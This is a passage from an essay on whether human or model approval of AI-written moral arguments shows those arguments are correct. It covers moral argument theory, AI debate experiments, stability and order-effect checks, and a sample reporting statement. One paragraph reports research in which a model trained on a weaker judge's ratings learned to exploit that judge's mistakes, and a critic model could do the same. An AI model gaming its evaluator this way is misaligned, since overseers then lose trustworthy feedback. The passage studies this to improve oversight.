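A lopsided result doesn't prove that raters recognised the right answer either. If 80% accept the argument for telling and only 20% accept the argument for withholding, raters may have favoured telling before they read the arguments. According to research discussed in *Problem with morality*, people tend to experience their moral convictions as objectively true and to react emotionally when someone challenges them. Raters who consider it unthinkable to deceive a dying man could reject the case for withholding without weighing it.

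Other people's confidence can help preserve minority opinions. In the Reddit experiment, participants in the minority wavered less often when their side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen, Shin and colleagues point out that this may help minorities resist pressure but also protect mistaken judgements from correction.

A side can also win because it has more arguments of the kind most people accept. Strimling and colleagues developed this idea into moral argument theory. They distinguish arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which nearly everyone finds relevant, from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which matter mainly to moral conservatives. The opinion that is easier to defend with the widely accepted kind has an "argument advantage", and they predict that it will spread.

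Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, explain how to measure this advantage. Participants see a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and tick the ones that could justify their own opinion and the ones that opponents would use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share who ticked it for one opinion from the share who ticked it for the other, then average the differences. Suppose the list for the nurse's dilemma had just three such arguments:

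| Argument | Ticked for telling | Ticked for withholding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional suffering | 20% | 80% | −0.60 |
| Denial of rights | 75% | 10% | +0.65 |
| Freedom of choice | 50% | 15% | +0.35 |

Telling would have an argument advantage of 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who hold an opinion and people who reject it give nearly the same scores, so the scores don't just reflect which side people are on.

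The strength of an opinion's connection to harm and fairness arguments predicts changes in its support fairly well. Strimling's 2019 study covered 74 issues and found that opinions with stronger connections to these arguments gained support faster. That would explain why support for gay rights has grown faster than support for abortion rights or affirmative action, where such considerations are "much less clear-cut", according to a passage quoted in Nautilus. The 2022 study forecast changes in 60 opinions and got the direction right for 68% of them.

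Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage correlated with change in opinion at 0.63. One clear failure was equal rights for legal immigrants and citizens, which the widely accepted arguments favour but which has lost public support.

These findings can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that harm, fairness and liberty make up much of morality. If so, public debate gradually favours better-justified opinions, and a clear winner in a both-sides test has some claim to be correct. Many people would say that growing acceptance of homosexuality is an example of debate working this way.

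The sceptical reading is that arguments succeed when they suit their audience's values, which is the starting premise of Eriksson and Strimling (2015), *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*. Their theory explains how an opinion can spread whether or not it is true. In the later version of the model, a liberal who hears an argument for the advantaged opinion switches to it with probability *s*, but switches away with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Conservatives switch in either direction with probability *s*, and follow the liberals because they increasingly hear arguments for the advantaged opinion.

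Experiments on persuasion give the sceptical reading some support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that people on both sides of politics can be won over by appeals to care and fairness, whereas typically conservative appeals work mainly on conservatives. Changing the type of argument can also change support for a policy even though the policy's merits stay the same. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* describes research in which liberals became more supportive of conservative positions when the arguments appealed to liberal values, but not when they appealed to conservative ones.

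The hopeful reading may still be right, since people may respond to harm and fairness because those things matter most. But a value everyone shares could be mistaken. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. The result on immigrant rights is also a problem for the hopeful reading, because it suggests that opinion can move away from the side with better harm and fairness arguments. A clear winner is probably some evidence of correctness if one already trusts the values its argument appeals to, but a both-sides test can't show whether those values deserve trust.

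Researchers can at least check whether a gap depends on the type of argument. If the case for withholding lost when it appealed to doctors' authority, they could ask the model for a version about preventing suffering. If the gap closes once both texts appeal to harm, it came from the choice of argument rather than the conclusion. A capable model can probably find harm arguments for nearly any position, as people do. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both appealed to harm, yet how much someone cared about harm in general did not predict their attitude.

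### Judging philosophy without an answer key

More debate may not solve these problems, because it is hard to know when there has been enough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, argued in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough in philosophy. People can keep changing their minds as new arguments appear and never know whether their current answer is final. A both-sides test in which each text answers a single objection samples an early stage of such a debate, so a side that wins 80% to 20% might lose after the next good reply.

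*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares philosophy with a weakness of image generators at the time, which often drew hands with too many or too few fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers got feedback quickly and easily. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise, as in double approval, where a bad answer looked good to most of its readers.

Carlsmith compares ethics with forecasting. Nobody can yet check a prediction about the distant future, but researchers can grade older or shorter-range predictions and learn which methods work. They never get this kind of feedback in ethics. They can find out where opinion converges, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right.

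The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, and in *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a probability of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs that settle important moral questions correctly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can often recognise better philosophy than they could produce, so philosophers could grade AIs on their reasoning, whatever conclusion they reached. The best AIs would then grade their successors. If this is right, experts who give high marks to arguments for both sides may be grading accurately. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. In that case, high marks for reasoning would not settle the nurse's question.

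The essay therefore discusses further evidence, such as agreement between AIs produced by different methods. It also describes Carl Shulman's proposal to find which ways of reasoning work best on questions with checkable answers, then apply them to questions without them. Both ideas seem better than counting approvals, but either could fail. Reasoning that works in physics may not work in ethics, especially if the right moral view depends on starting with the right intuitions. When a reader of Dai's 2019 essay suggested trusting models of philosophical reasoning once they kept agreeing, Dai replied that the models could all fail on a kind of problem nobody had thought to test.

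### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

The table assumes large samples, comparative wording and texts that clearly defend their assigned sides. The percentages are approval rates for telling and withholding, based on raters' own verdicts unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 74% | On this dilemma, approval is about as good a guide as a coin toss. | Which conclusion is wrong, and whether any rater was unreasonable |
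| 95% and 55% | Approval multiplies the odds that a conclusion is correct by at most 1.7. | Whether the more popular conclusion is the correct one |
| High approval for both texts, but the same verdicts in both groups | The approval question recorded politeness or praise for the writing. | Whether these raters can recognise a correct conclusion |
| Double approval that nearly disappears when raters know about the coin toss | Raters were relying on the model's apparent choice of side. | Whether the model deserves that reliance |
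| 80% and 20%, with 80% choosing telling without any argument | The texts made no overall difference to the verdicts. | Whether the raters' prior opinion is right |
| 80% and 50%, with an even split without any argument | Only the argument for telling had an overall effect. | Whether telling is correct, suits these raters' values or had the better text |
| 30% and 28%, with most raters answering "neither is better" | Neither text convinced most of its readers. | Whether the reasons really are balanced |
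| Most raters accept the false side of known-answer items | Their approval is poor evidence on questions like these, and there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. | Whether they judge moral arguments any better |
| Most raters reject the false side of known-answer items but approve both sides of contested dilemmas | They can resist some bad arguments, but their approval is weak evidence on the contested dilemmas. | Whether those dilemmas have answers that the raters missed |

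## What to change when both sides win approval

A researcher who finds double approval can change how raters judge the arguments and run the test again, but lower approval the second time does not necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose a change makes raters warier, so that approval in the nurse's dilemma falls from 80% and 74% to 65% and 60%. Excess approval drops from 54 points to 25, but the largest share of approvals that can be correct stays at 52%. Raters have become harder to persuade without getting better at telling which conclusion is correct.

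### Letting raters see both arguments

The best-supported fix is to show every rater both arguments. Each half of a both-sides test is a short version of the single-advocate format, in which one model argues for one answer and the rater can usually question it. Deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer has the same structure, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In the debate format, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers before the rater chooses. AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

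In a debate, the model arguing for telling the painful truth can point out that the nurse would be answering a direct question, not volunteering it. Someone who reads only the argument for withholding the truth has to notice this without help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and a larger team, October 2026) reports 507 human judgements from five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them before losing interest. People chose an answer, went through three rounds of argument from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

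| Format | Right before | Right after | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Single advocate (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The 16-point gain after debate probably overstates the benefit of the format. The debate group started out worse, which left it more room to improve, and the two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The last two columns are more convincing evidence for debate. People who heard a single advocate were about as likely to abandon a right answer (44%) as a wrong one (41%). After a debate, 11% abandoned a right answer and 35% a wrong one. The single advocate also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

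Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined the independent verdicts of three people who had read the same debate and gave confident people more weight. Discussing the debate afterwards left accuracy at about 62% but raised confidence from 66 to 71. A panel of ethicists should therefore vote before its members talk to one another.

Debates improved model judges' accuracy less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The team also told some model judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had them discuss their verdicts in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In groups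 that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Wrong answers can therefore prevail in a group of identical models, so researchers who use model raters should choose several different models and keep their verdicts separate.

### Debate on questions where people have strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on scientific claims about COVID-19, a more divisive subject than supersonic aviation policy. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged the claims in 448 debates and 448 single-advocate sessions. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and had access to relevant sources.

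Judges with mainstream views were talked out of a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-advocate sessions. Among sessions where the judge started out right, the figures were about 13% and 36%. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single advocate. Sceptics also did somewhat better with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

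GPT-4o argued for the true side in about half of the single-advocate sessions and the false side in the rest, so we can rescore them as a both-sides test. Judges ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. These rates add up to 147%, an excess of 47 points, which is close to the nurse's 54. If the two kinds of session were equally common, about 57% of accepted answers would be right. The judges' own first answers were right 61% of the time, and their verdicts after debates were right 70% of the time.

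Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single advocate, so in the second case they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

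### What earlier and later debate experiments add

Earlier results had looked even better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people about science-fiction stories they had not read, while the models arguing for answers could read and quote the stories. People answered 60% of the questions correctly by themselves, 78% after questioning a single advocate and 88% after a debate. When models acted as judges, their accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive but fell when the single advocate was.

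Much of that benefit may have come from the hidden text, since debaters could supply facts the judges lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested model judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than with a single advocate on every task, but when they had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer alone. Kenton and colleagues call the single advocate a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

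They also let the single advocate choose its own side, as a model does in ordinary use. The judges were just as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. This is evidence that ratings don't track correctness even when the model chooses its own side, though it comes only from model judges and factual or reasoning questions. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

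Later results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) fit the idea that debate helps when the model criticising an answer is better at spotting errors than the judge is alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to train a model on mathematics, not just to judge finished models. A model trained on ratings from a weaker judge that saw only its answers soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate and improved the model's mathematics, although the critic could also learn to exploit the judge unless the researchers constrained it.

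The simplest version of this repair for a both-sides test is to show the two existing texts side by side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early experiment with ChatGPT, found that seeing explanations for both sides made people more accurate in cases where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong. But showing both explanations wasn't significantly better than giving people relevant passages to read. Having each model answer the other may work better because it exposes errors that neither text would reveal by itself.

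### Measuring improvement without an answer key

All the gains in accuracy described above come from questions with known answers. The October 2026 paper warns that if debate changed people's minds on subjective questions, their judgement would not necessarily have improved. The case for withholding the news can be made without lying, so the other side in a debate may have nothing to expose.

Debate also makes excess approval useless as a measure of success. Each rater now gives one verdict after reading both texts, so the shares for telling and withholding can't add up to more than 100%, even if raters are choosing whichever text has the nicer prose. A rerun of the nurse's dilemma needs other measures, and three seem practical.

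The first is agreement between separate groups. Two models of different ability each write one argument for telling and one for withholding. One group reads the stronger model's case for telling alongside the weaker model's case for withholding, and a second group reads the reverse. If 75% of the first group and 45% of the second choose telling, 30 points of the result depend on which model wrote which text. Shares of 62% and 58% would be encouraging. With 100 raters per group, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a researcher should average it over many dilemmas. The test is hard to pass because an advocate's skill matters even when judges see both sides, as it did in Suttle and Lillis's appeal cases.

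The second measure is stability after a delay. People change their moral verdicts even when nobody argues with them, so the researcher needs to know how often that happens. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On the footbridge case, 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other, and on another dilemma 20% did. When someone reverses, at least one of their two judgements is wrong, so if 20% of people reverse, at most 90% of all the judgements can be right.

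Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial choices, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. The rate in the second of the two studies implies that any two of a person's answers to the same controversial choice would differ about a fifth of the time. On uncontroversial choices in that study, the rate of departure was only about 1%.

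In the nurse's test, 15% of a debate group might therefore reverse their verdicts after a week without this being a cause for concern. Researchers should compare the debate group with a group that judged the same case twice without reading an argument. If the debate group reverses no more often, its verdicts are about as stable as moral verdicts usually are. Researchers should also ask people why they reversed, since some may have thought of a better argument.

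The third measure is whether verdicts stay the same when the arguments switch order. If the argument for telling wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the order accounts for the 20-point difference. For model raters, the researcher can present both orders to the same model in separate conversations and count only the verdicts that don't change.

The way models take turns can matter as much as the order of the texts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models assign blame in 1,000 disputed personal conflicts from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasoning, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of conflicts, while its partners did so in 28% or more. But when the models answered in turn, earlier verdicts strongly influenced GPT-4.1.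 Testing only the first arrangement would have made it look very hard to sway.

Raters could pass all three tests just by keeping their initial opinions. The October 2026 team instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false belief about a topic, and reading a debate tended to strengthen that belief. Carro and colleagues found that their model judge gave fairly consistent verdicts in debates about moral dilemmas, and they suspected that its prior beliefs explained much of the consistency.

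Asking raters for a verdict before and after the debate helps to detect this. Suppose 11% of raters who first favoured telling switch sides, compared with 35% of those who first favoured withholding. On the science questions, this kind of imbalance favoured the correct answer. On the nurse's dilemma, it would be some evidence for telling if it persisted when the researcher changed the order of the texts and which model argued each side. If almost nobody switches, the researcher has learned little beyond what raters already thought.

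### Smaller repairs

Requiring accurate claims is worthwhile whenever an argument depends on facts, because this requirement weakened the case for conspiracy theories. A researcher can test its effect by comparing the original texts with fact-checked versions. The requirement has helped if approval falls for the side that relied on false claims and readers can still tell which side each text defends.

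It also takes little effort to tell raters why the text exists, which here means saying that the researcher assigned the model its side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them about a policy reduced its effect by 6.8 points. These people wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they hadn't stopped listening. But a warning may lower approval of both arguments, as in the example of 65% and 60%. It has helped raters tell the two arguments apart only if approval of one side falls much further than approval of the other. Researchers can use known-answer items to check whether that side is the wrong one.

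Asking raters to write down the strongest objection before giving a verdict is reasonable, but little direct evidence supports it. It might give a lone reader part of what an opponent supplies in a debate. However, telling people to consider arguments on both sides did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. A fair trial would have half the raters write an objection and the other half write a summary of equal length, so that both groups spend the same time on the text. Writing objections works if the objection group rejects more wrong answers on items with known answers without rejecting more right ones.

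Waiting a few days before asking for a verdict is even weaker, because Teng and colleagues found that persuasion can last. The delay is more useful if raters read the opposing argument in the meantime. If the two groups were 54 points apart on the first day and 10 points apart a week later, the first ratings mostly reflected which text people had read.

The last repair changes only how researchers report their results. They should publish an approval rate for a moral answer only alongside the rates for the opposite answer and for a bare recommendation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people more likely to adopt a model's answer whether it was correct or incorrect. The comparison with a bare recommendation matters too because, in the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, recommendations without reasons worked as well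 as full arguments. Readers need both comparisons to see how little a high approval rate may mean, although reporting them doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

### A model reporting statement

The statement below uses invented results for the nurse's dilemma. A full study would report the same kinds of figures for every dilemma, plus averages for the whole set.

> Before being assigned a side, the model favoured telling the man in 70% of its answers, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on how the question listed the options. It then wrote five arguments for each side and refused none. Two hundred online raters each read one argument; 80% of those who read an argument for telling chose telling, and 74% of those who read an argument for withholding chose withholding. Excess approval was 54 points, with a margin of error of 12. If one of the two conclusions is correct, at most 52% of the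 accepted conclusions were correct. Among raters who read no argument, 55% chose telling and 45% chose withholding. When the model gave a recommendation without reasons, 62% chose telling if it recommended telling, and 52% chose withholding if it recommended withholding. On known-answer items, raters accepted the right answer 75% of the time after an argument for it, and the wrong answer 70% of the time after an argument for the wrong answer. Another 200 raters read both arguments, and 66% chose telling when its argument came first, compared with 61% when it came second. A week later, 15% of these raters had reversed their verdict, compared with 14% of those who had read no argument. Approval of a single argument is not evidence that the model's answer to this dilemma is correct. Raters who saw both arguments modestly preferred telling, but the study did not establish whether that preference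 is right.

Researchers who have ratings for only one side can still report them accurately: "Eighty per cent of raters accepted the model's answer. We did not measure how many would have accepted the opposite answer from the same model, so this figure does not show that raters recognised a correct answer."
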